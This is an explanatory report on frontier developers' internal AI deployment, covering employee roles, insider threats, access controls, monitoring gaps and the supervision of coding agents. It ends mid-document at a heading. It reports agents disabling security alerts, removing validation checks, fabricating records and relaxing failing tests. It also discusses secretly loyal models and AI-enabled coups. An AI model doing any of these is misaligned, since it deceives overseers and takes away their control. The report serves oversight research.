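# Developer Employees as Users and Overseers of Internally Deployed AI

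## What is internal deployment, and what do employees do in it?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that develops it, whether or not the model is also available outside. Frontier developers, which are companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually give a new model to their own staff weeks or months before any customer has access. Staff use it for programming, analysis and, increasingly, building its successor. They now delegate much of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step coding or research work under varying degrees of human direction.

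Employees use these systems, often with access to a model that is stronger or less restricted than any on sale. They are also overseers if they direct, approve, review or can stop an agent's work. A bank that licenses a coding agent has users and overseers too, but an agent inside an AI developer may be editing the training code, safety tests or training data of later models, so an error that nobody catches can pass into those models.

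Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, available inside the company six weeks before announcing it publicly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes the dates, 24 February and 7 April 2026, from Anthropic's own documents. Even after the announcement, only a small group of cybersecurity partners received the model, because Anthropic judged that general sale would speed up attacks on operating systems and browsers. Staff had been using it in their work well before the announcement. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have managed without any AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this result and adds that the true gain was probably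 somewhat lower.

This internal-only period varies a good deal in length. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could find only a three-week period when outside testers had access, but the internal period may have been longer.

### Where the definitions part

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words but adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. Outsiders know least about these systems. Stix and colleagues worry most about them because they expect companies to keep some of their strongest systems internal for as long as they are in use.

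This definition excludes every model that is also on the market. Under a strict reading, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed once the cybersecurity partners had access, no matter how Anthropic's engineers continued to use it. A publicly sold model doesn't count even if it edits the company's training code.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to this and instead define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" inside the developer: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, or maintaining the core infrastructure. They argue that most of the concerns apply whether or not customers can also buy the model, because the questions about autonomy and controls are the same. They would use a separate term, "unreleased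 models", for systems that only the developer can use. These pose a further problem because outsiders can hardly judge what a thief could do with them.

This second definition also misses some cases. Kwon and Casper mention companies that might use a powerful internal system to study users' private behaviour or to tune an engagement algorithm, and neither use is clearly on the list of privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model available only to its developer will very likely do privileged work at some point and so meet their definition anyway. That seems right for the strongest models, but less obviously so for specialised ones.

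Delaney and colleagues take a position in between, defining "internal use" to cover all unreleased models, plus released ones whose internal version has enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters. This definition excludes an ordinary released model with ordinary permissions, even if it does AI research all day. How much the exclusion matters depends on how "expanded access" is interpreted, since an agent that can write to the company's private codebase arguably has it.

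The broad sense of internal deployment is the useful one for questions about staff, because a reviewer who checks an agent's code has the same job before and after a model's release.

### The roles an employee can hold

Employees' simplest role is as users of the model. A customer reaches a model through a metered, logged interface with limited permissions. According to Kwon and Casper, an employee may also be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request), adjust the model's behavioural guidelines or connect it to new tools. This freedom creates an insider threat, the risk that an employee or contractor uses authorised access to misuse, steal or alter a model.

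A user who hands a whole job to an agent sets its task by choosing the goal, the data and tools it can use, and the point at which it should stop. Anthropic says its people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one of its examples, tens of thousands of training jobs started to fail after a routine upgrade. The engineer gave Claude a short piece of text and access to the computing cluster, and left the diagnosis to it. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. Because the instruction was short and the access was wide, much of the human control over that job came from the engineer's decision, before it started, about what Claude could access.

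Some steps, such as deleting data or changing a live product, may need a person's consent while the job is running. The employee who gives it is an approver of actions. An approver typically sees one proposed step with a little context, and the agent waits for an answer.

A code reviewer comes in later, after the work is done but before it takes effect. The reviewer usually checks a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that has not yet been merged. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When the company ran this tool over its past changes, it concluded that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. It is harder to learn how much a person still reads. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their training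 pipelines a human expert reviews, and by what method. This is one of the four disclosures they would ask for first.

Alert responders review cases flagged by an automated monitor, which is an AI system or classifier that examines agents' activity. At Anthropic, about 50 high-priority cases a week reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A responder may have had no part in the task and has to work out from a transcript what the agent was doing and whether anyone had asked for it.

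Managers authorise use by deciding whether a model is ready for wide internal access, who gets it and for what. These decisions determine what other employees have to supervise, though the managers themselves may never read an agent's output. Before Mythos Preview went into wide internal use, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test its alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Someone has to decide whether such a test is long enough and its results good enough. For decisions of this kind, Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team that would enforce the rules from day to day.

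One engineer can hold four of these roles in an afternoon by using the model to plan an experiment, setting an agent to run it, approving the steps that need consent, and reviewing the pull request at the end. The change has then formally passed several human checks, but the same person did all of them and also wanted the experiment to work.

### Helpful-only models, safety cases and the system boundary

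A helpful-only model is a version without the refusals and filters of the public one. Developers need such versions for testing, because they can't measure how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Delaney and colleagues give examples from the testing of Mythos Preview. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much a helpful-only snapshot helped people with virology protocols, comparing them with a group that had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a group that had no AI. Other tests used helpful-only variants to measure raw capability at evading safeguards and running influence operations. Kwon and Casper add that developers use these versions in research and development wherever an unrestricted model is more valuable. An unreleased model isn't necessarily helpful-only, since it can still refuse harmful requests, and a publicly available model may have a helpful-only version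 inside the company. Permissions are also separate from refusals, so an agent with all its refusals intact may still be able to change training code.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with a test result, a measurement or a record. Anthropic assesses the risks of its models, and its safeguards against them, in a periodic *Risk Report*. The August 2026 edition uses this structure to address misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims. Very roughly, it is that the models probably lack the ability to do serious harm covertly, that they very probably have no severe and pervasive hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably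 prevent the worst outcomes if some narrower misalignment did exist. Employees are involved in the last step, because the safeguards include review of pull requests.

Every safety case needs a system boundary, which determines the people, machines and organisations it covers. The boundary is fairly easy to draw for a product on sale. But Kwon and Casper point out that an internal agent may call other AI systems, modify the code those systems depend on and launch training runs that change later models, which makes it hard to say where "the system" stops. It is also hard to decide whether the people around the agent are part of the system. Suppose a safety case includes the premise that a person reviews every change to the training code. If the boundary includes only the model and its monitors, this premise is an assumption about the surroundings, and nobody has to show how well the reviewers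 do their job. If it includes the reviewers too, the developer must measure their workload, their training and the share of errors they miss.

### How much of the work agents do

The fullest public figures come from Anthropic. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent Claude Code in preview. By May 2026 the share had passed 80 per cent. In September it was above 90 per cent, according to an amended stock-market filing that Rai reported on in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* on 3 November.

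The volume has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to the filing, the daily average per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not be comparable, since a few people who run very many agents can raise the average far above what is typical. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But reviewers who read everything would, on the later figure, have to read about 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude generates.

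Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses a broader measure. It grades work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

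Other developers have released less comparable information. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, mentions OpenAI's disclosure that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without a stated starting share, the figure gives little indication of how much of the work people still do.

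All of these numbers are self-reported, and small choices of method can change them. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated approximately 90 per cent of the company's code. Four months later, the company put the figure for merged code at "more than 80%". The two figures can both be true if they count different things. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two weaknesses that Anthropic concedes in the automation index: the industry has no standard method, and using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports the findings of a workshop at the Georgetown University research centre, said in January that the evidence on the whole subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

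A partial outside check came in November from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR had about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI assistance. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish, and METR's researchers did not all agree. The estimate concerns the speed of progress, so it makes heavy use of agents more believable but does not confirm the figures of 26 per cent or 30,000.

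METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability gains. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the filing, which explains that the company based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

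## How could an employee misuse an internal model, and what stands in the way?

An employee with bad intentions may have access to a stronger or less restricted model than any customer, and already works inside the network where it runs. A guide by Delaney and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, treats such people separately from models that misbehave on their own. Delaney and colleagues argue that internal models worsen the ordinary insider threat because a model is a powerful tool for someone planning harm and is also worth stealing. They count contractors as insiders, and contractors were involved in one of the clearest public cases of misused access to a restricted model.

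### Three harms and the cases on record

The guide names three outcomes: sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse of a model, and theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run it.

A saboteur corrupts the work that produces later models, for example by poisoning their training data, tampering with safety tests or altering the AI graders that score a model during training. The damage can compound because a corrupted model may help to train the next one. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, but denied press reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.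 xAI said someone had bypassed its normal review and changed the system prompt without authorisation. The change affected a live product rather than research, but Kwon and Casper worry about the same kind of redirection in internal systems, and add that a badly written prompt could cause it by accident.

Neither case seems to have required a powerful model. The people involved needed access to a training system or to a short piece of text. Agents increase the possible scale of misuse and make it somewhat harder to investigate, because investigators would have to work out whether an employee asked for a harmful change or an agent made it unprompted.

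The theft cases mostly concern trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. xAI has sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about Grok before a planned move to OpenAI.

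The files Ding took could have helped a rival build AI infrastructure, but they didn't include a working model. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Delaney and colleagues point out that the thief could also train away the model's refusals or use it to automate AI research elsewhere. Unlike either kind of theft, misuse doesn't require taking anything out of the company, so an employee who asks an internal model to plan a cyberattack may never trip a system that looks for large outgoing files.

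There appears to be no public case of an employee using an internal model to build a weapon or mount a large attack. The closest is the contractor case in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers write and rate training examples, exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for querying models, and used it for models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it in April from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

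*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), published in April, may describe the same episode. It reports that a handful of people reached the model through a contractor-linked system and had been using it since its limited release. Fortune (2026) quoted a security expert, Lindner, who thought the access showed that US adversaries probably had the model too. Lindner was inferring this from how easy the breach was, not reporting an actual foreign user.

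The small number of cases should not be very reassuring. Investigators could search the account where Ding left copies, but when the misuse consists of a conversation with the developer's own model, only the developer can look for it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want a developer to argue that its staff won't cause these harms based on three factors: whether an insider has the means, is inclined to use them, and would have the chance to do so undetected. Harm requires all three, so in principle a developer only has to remove one. Delaney and colleagues still recommend giving evidence on all three, in case one argument fails.

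An insider's means are their own skills and resources plus whatever the model adds. A developer can measure what the model adds through controlled experiments that compare experts using the internal model on weapons-related tasks with experts who have only public models and other sources. It can also compare benchmark scores in virology, chemistry and hacking, and test whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. But arguments that insiders lack the means are the most likely to weaken as models improve, and this argument already looks weak. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help the relevant biological and chemical threat actors. The models stay below the company's threshold for novel weapons because Anthropic rewrote it, and the test is now whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

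An employee might misuse an internal model out of personal grievance or misguided ideology, or because they work for a foreign government. The evidence about this risk consists of background checks, records of staff who broke security rules (whether or not they meant harm) and counts of people flagged as a concern. Delaney and colleagues treat a low count as a point in the developer's favour. That seems too generous without some measure of how good the flagging is, because the count will also be low if the developer doesn't look for such people. They concede that even excellent personnel security can't eliminate foreign agents.

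Opportunity depends on permissions, monitoring and the physical and technical barriers around a model. It is the easiest of the three to test, since a developer can hire people to play a malicious insider, acting alone or with the backing of a foreign intelligence service, and see how far they get. The guide also covers whether employees know how to recognise coercion and can report it confidentially. A background check from three years ago won't reveal that an engineer who has no wish to harm the company is now being blackmailed.

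The factors are less independent than the scheme suggests. A virologist whose job is to test helpful-only models, for example, has both the skill and the access because the job requires them. Unless someone else can see and stop the work, the safety argument depends on a judgement about the virologist's character.

Outsiders will find most of this hard to check. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send regulators the details of their insider controls in a confidential annex, since publishing them would help the people the controls are supposed to stop. That is sensible, but it means the public evidence consists mainly of admissions, leaks and court cases.

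### Why measure against public models?

Under the IAPS standard, a developer need only argue that internal use poses no meaningfully greater *marginal* risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools. The reasoning is that keeping an employee away from an internal model achieves little if anyone can get the same help from a public chatbot. The safety argument should therefore concentrate on what differs: stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

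Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were the same underlying model, as Lawfare explains, but Fable, the version for general use, sent the weaker Opus 4.8 questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and copying the model. A comparison of raw capability would therefore show no difference between someone using Mythos 5 and a member of the public using Fable 5. A good assessment of marginal risk would show that nearly all of that risk comes from the safeguards Mythos 5 lacks.

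The standard works fairly well for misuse, but sabotage has no public baseline to subtract, because a member of the public can't edit a developer's training data even with the best chatbot. Practically all the risk from a saboteur inside the company is therefore marginal. For stolen weights, the natural comparison is with models that anyone can download. If a stolen model is barely better than the best of these, the thief has gained little, however much the developer lost.

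A bigger objection to measuring marginal risk is that the baseline changes. If a competitor releases a model that gives real help with biological weapons, every other developer's marginal risk falls, although the world has become more dangerous and their own employees are no less able to cause harm. A developer could also compare each internal model with last month's public ones, find a modest difference every time, and over two years accept a level of risk that it would have rejected as a single step.

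Both problems are reasons to report absolute risk alongside the comparison rather than to drop the comparison. Anthropic does this in its August report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) notes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If a rival's release made the marginal figure look better, readers would still have the absolute one.

### What each control stops

Access tiers come first because most other controls depend on them. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between permission to query a model, to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) and to handle its weights. They want developers to count the people at each level. Someone who can only query the model can misuse it but can't easily steal or alter it. Fine-tuning lets someone remove refusals or plant a hidden behaviour, and access to weights makes theft possible. The counts should include retired models, because those that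 are still highly capable remain worth stealing.

Access tiers still let most technical staff query the model, because they need to for their jobs. An employee without fine-tuning permission may also have it in effect if they can direct an agent to launch a training run, so a tier has to cover what a person's agents can do as well as what their own account can do.

Requiring separate permission to use helpful-only models addresses catastrophic misuse more directly. A developer can restrict these models to a few testers and give everyone else a model that refuses harmful requests. This doesn't prevent theft or sabotage that looks like ordinary engineering, and the testers are often specialists in the dangerous subject they are testing. The restriction also fails if the safeguards can be off without anyone deciding that they should be.

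At Anthropic, from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and write training examples. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Turning off the classifiers doesn't make a model helpful-only, because the model may still refuse on its own. But nobody had chosen these people for access to a less protected system.

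The usual defence against a lone thief is to require approval from several people. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. This is a form of separation of duties, in which no one can approve their own request alone. The company also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Weights run to terabytes, so a slow transfer gives security staff more time to notice a theft. Users of privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour.

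A two-person rule for access can fail if the two people collude or if a busy colleague approves a plausible request without asking much. The rule also doesn't control what the person does after getting access. Requiring a second person to approve every chatbot query would be unworkable, so the rule mostly doesn't cover misuse through queries. The corresponding control against sabotage is code review, whose value depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the code.

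Logging can cover staff conversations that approval can't. If a developer records every interaction and looks for unusual patterns, it can deter misuse and reconstruct any that occurs. According to the February report, Anthropic monitored employees' use of its coding agent, except for a "fairly small minority" who had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor couldn't yet provide. That is a reasonable ground for opting out, but it leaves some of the people with access to sensitive data unmonitored.

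By August, roughly half of the text that agents processed passed through a monitor at some point, according to the security blog rud.is (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still didn't cover all agent use and was too easy to switch off. Researchers looking for misbehaving models review the resulting cases. A monitor built to catch such models may miss an employee who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces for a well-behaved agent, because the agent is doing what the user asked at each step.

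Logs also have to exist before anyone can search them. When Anthropic discovered the gap on its contractor platforms, it had to have a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the raw transcripts for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate tests, and the other 62 from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web does not report a result for the 757. Those teams may well have been doing legitimate testing, but in a check for insider misuse, an independent reader would be most useful for their transcripts.

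Vetting is the only control here that acts on motive and can cover all three harms. It works best against people with a discoverable record, and worst against a foreign agent with a prepared history or an employee whose loyalties change after hiring. Its strength is also limited by the least careful organisation that does it. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted those 50,000 people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable threat actors that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job (testing a model by attacking it) at a vendor.

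A review before internal release, such as the 24-hour test that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, gives the developer a chance to withhold a model from most employees or give them only a filtered version. It can also show whether the model refuses plainly harmful requests from staff. Transformer describes the worst case, in which an insider strips out a model's safety filters and sets it to run a massive cyberattack. A pre-release test reveals little about that risk, because the insider changes the model after it has been tested.

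### What developers admit about sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, aims to protect weights against most attackers. In the February report, Anthropic says two groups remain out of scope: "sophisticated insiders" and nation-state attackers with highly advanced methods. It says defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

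A footnote applies the phrase to any insider, whatever their skill, who has standing access to the machines that handle the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who keeps Claude running would qualify from their first day. On a literal reading, the definition may even include people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since Claude also runs on their clouds. So the standard covers insiders who are far from the weights but leaves out many of those who are close to them. The controls described above still apply to the people left out and may stop some of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that those controls are enough.

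Anthropic's separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers only what the model might do and excludes intentional harm by humans. Together, the two documents contain a detailed case about a disloyal model, but their treatment of a disloyal engineer with access to the weights is mostly a statement that the problem is unsolved.

The Next Web and rud.is mention no change to the exclusion in their accounts of the August report. That is weak evidence that the exclusion still stands, since both were writing about other things. In the August report, Anthropic writes that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raises its retrospective rating of the risk its models posed then from very low to low. It also thinks similar unknown gaps are more likely than it had believed. This may be the most useful sentence in the document for anyone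 judging insider controls, because the February assessment went wrong by overlooking a group of people.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably defeat. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professionals, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, SL4 the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organisations, and SL5 those organisations' top-priority operations. To counter insiders, the report recommends cutting the number of people authorised to access weights, keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, and running a programme specifically for insider threats. It also lists bribery and extortion of employees among the ways to steal weights, so the higher levels need personnel security too.

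RAND's scale therefore first covers insiders at its middle level, SL3, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes insiders with access to model weights. ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, although the similar names are a coincidence and Anthropic doesn't claim that the two are equivalent.

Anthropic seems to agree that the industry should do better. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, contains both commitments for Anthropic and recommendations for all developers. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations include security against insiders "up to and including the CEO" and name RAND's SL4. In the same month, Anthropic said in its *Risk Report* that it couldn't yet defend the weights against its own engineers.

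### When the insider runs the company

Every control described so far is weaker against executives, as the recommendation to include the chief executive suggests. A company's leaders mostly run the controls on its staff. Executives decide who belongs in which tier and who may use a helpful-only model. When an executive's request needs a second person's approval, that person is usually a subordinate. Nobody below executives is well placed to vet them. They can also decide who reads the logs, and they have the final say on internal release.

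*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how misuse of internal AI could help someone seize a country. Anyone attempting this has needed many soldiers, officials, technicians and others to cooperate, and these people have sometimes refused. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. If one developer's AI also speeds up AI research, the developer may pull far ahead of everyone else, and its best systems may exist only inside the company. A few leaders could then have sole use of exceptional abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They might also train models to be secretly loyal to them and supply these models to government and the armed forces. Stix and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which fast internal progress allows power to accumulate without anyone outside detecting it, weakening democratic institutions gradually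 or abruptly.

The argument depends heavily on how large the lead becomes, and sceptics can point out that leads have been short. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic has an internal system, known only as Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. On the company's capability index, Model 2 scores about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with wide error bars, which thezvi estimates is worth about a month of progress. A month's lead wouldn't be enough to take over a country, but thezvi suspects that the index understates the difference. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. The gap was therefore larger on research work, which could widen the lead further through the mechanism that Davidson and colleagues describe.

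Another reply is that software can't occupy a building. Data centres need power and staff, armies still consist mostly of people, and a government that noticed a plot could cut the electricity. This is a good answer for present systems, but it becomes weaker as armed forces automate, especially if the AI systems have secret loyalties, because the government would then have installed the compromised systems itself.

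The proposed remedies have drawbacks. Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to have access to the strongest capabilities, and they want models to refuse to help with a coup no matter who inside the company asks. Wider access makes it harder for one group to monopolize these capabilities, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse or steal the model, a risk that access tiers are meant to limit. Giving access to a government may just move the temptation from a chief executive to a head of state. The refusal rule looks more promising because it adds no new users, but it requires that no one, including founders, can get a helpful-only version on their own authority, and that outside auditors can confirm this.

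The probability of any of this is hard to estimate, and a coup by a developer's leadership remains hypothetical, unlike stolen files and sabotaged training runs. But an approval rule that the most powerful person in the company can waive gives no protection against that person, whether they want to stage a coup or misuse the model in some other way.

### How the United States vets people who handle dangerous pathogens

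Other industries also develop hazardous products internally before bringing them to market. Stix and colleagues reviewed several of these industries and focused on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these resembles harm from AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly it can spread. Limits on internal access and use were a recurring theme.

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a US laboratory must register with the government before it can hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Everyone who will have access needs individual approval, which lasts at most three years and requires an FBI check for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so anyone who could open the freezer needs approval. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess a person's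 suitability beforehand and keep assessing it, partly through reports from colleagues. The FBI also checks whoever owns or controls a private laboratory.

AI developers, by contrast, choose their own staff, and no outside body has to approve the people at the top. Stix and colleagues propose tiered access based on need, potentially with security clearances. The pathogen rules are a close fit for people who handle weights, since there are relatively few of them and a copy of the weights, like a live culture, can be used to make more. Anthropic's category of "sophisticated insiders" already includes people who can request access, which makes it much like the government's category, but Anthropic uses it to identify people its standard doesn't cover.

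Individual FBI checks are a much poorer fit for people who only query a model. Checking 50,000 contractors would take a long time, and most of them do work that poses no danger if the filters are on. It would be faster to keep the filters on and require clearance only for people who need them off.

Clearance has limits even in settings it suits. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist with years of authorised access. The extra suitability checks for people working with Tier 1 agents were introduced only after the attacks.

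The US government has also tried a much blunter rule for AI. In 2026 the Commerce Department placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that, according to Lawfare, barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic cut off both models for all its customers. A nationality test is quicker than an FBI check on each person, but it would exclude loyal foreign engineers and still admit an American with a grievance and access to the weights.

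## How do employees supervise agents that write code and run experiments?

Most employees who can use an internal model don't want to misuse it, but they have trouble keeping track of what it does for them. They start supervising an agent when they word its task and continue after it stops. What they know and what they can still prevent change considerably during that time.

### One change from start to finish

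Suppose an engineer at an AI developer maintains a slow program that removes duplicate documents from training data. She asks an agent to make it faster and then run a small training experiment to confirm that the filtered data are as good as before. Such work usually follows this order.

At the start, the employee sees her own instruction and the agent's permissions. She has more control now than she will later, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. She can narrow the task or give the agent a copy of the data instead of the original. The permissions can be very wide. OpenAI's staff can connect an internally deployed model to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November safety post. The wording of the instruction matters too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*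 mentions a user who told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

The agent then works, perhaps for hours. The engineer can read its commands and edits as they appear and interrupt at any point, but she may well be busy with something else. According to the publication Every, nearly everyone at OpenAI was using the desktop app for Codex, the company's coding agent, within weeks of the release of GPT-5.5. Engineers there have no usage limits, so one engineer can have several agents write fixes for a batch of interface bugs, try them in test versions of the product and click through the results in a browser. An engineer running several such sessions can't follow them all line by line.

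When the engineer checks on the agent after an hour, it has already rewritten the matching routine and run it many times. She can stop the next step and throw the code away, but she can't take back a file the agent has sent outside the company, or recover one it has overwritten if no copy exists.

People still step in often. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. An intervention might mean correcting a badly misunderstood goal or just supplying a missing password, and these imply very different amounts of supervision. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody stepped in. It still suggests that engineers can't yet routinely start a long task and leave it unattended. But a large minority of the successful tasks needed no help, which is likely to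 make people less inclined to watch the next one.

In the example, the agent now needs approval to run its new program on the full data store, which is outside its permissions. The engineer gets a request showing one command and perhaps a sentence of explanation, and she can block the action completely. But the command runs code that the agent wrote earlier in the session, so approving the command also means approving code she may not have read.

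Software can handle some of this reviewing. OpenAI lists "auto-review" among its controls for persistent agents such as OpenClaw, which keep working over long periods. The other controls include a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach) and a separate identity for agents. When fewer requests go to a person, the agent has to stop less often, and the person probably reads each request more carefully.

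After the experiment runs, the engineer sees a short summary and perhaps a chart comparing models trained on the old and new data. She can't recover the computing time, but she can inspect the raw results or ask for another run before anyone relies on them. She has some reason to look beyond the summary. When OpenAI used other agents to search for misconduct, it found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI was trying to provoke such behaviour, so these findings don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

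The agent then opens a pull request. Automated tests run, and at Anthropic the automated Claude reviewer also reads the change. A second engineer sees the altered lines, a description that the agent probably wrote, and the test results. The old program is still running, so the reviewer can block the change before it can harm the training data. The reviewer usually doesn't see the agent's session, including which commands it ran, what data it opened, and how many experiments it tried before reporting one. If the agent relaxed a test that its faster routine had failed, the test now passes, and the reviewer has to notice the edit to the test to catch the problem.

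Once someone merges the change, the new program processes the next batch of training data. Restoring the old code may take minutes, but if the new program has been dropping useful documents, the developer must also rebuild the data, and any model already trained on the faulty data will still be affected.

An automated monitor also scores the session, either while the agent works or after it stops. If the monitor flags something, the person handling the alert may see the transcript and an explanation of the suspected misconduct. That person can stop the agent if it is still running, cut off its access or ask for the change to be reversed. A pull request can wait a day for a reviewer, so the flag may come before the merge, but the early warning only helps if someone connects the flagged session with the pull request.

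The monitor's job is also narrower than the reviewer's. It looks for agents that act against their users' intentions or the company's rules. An agent that tries in good faith to speed up the program but gets the matching wrong has done neither, so the tests and the reviewer have to catch that mistake.

### OpenAI's first system

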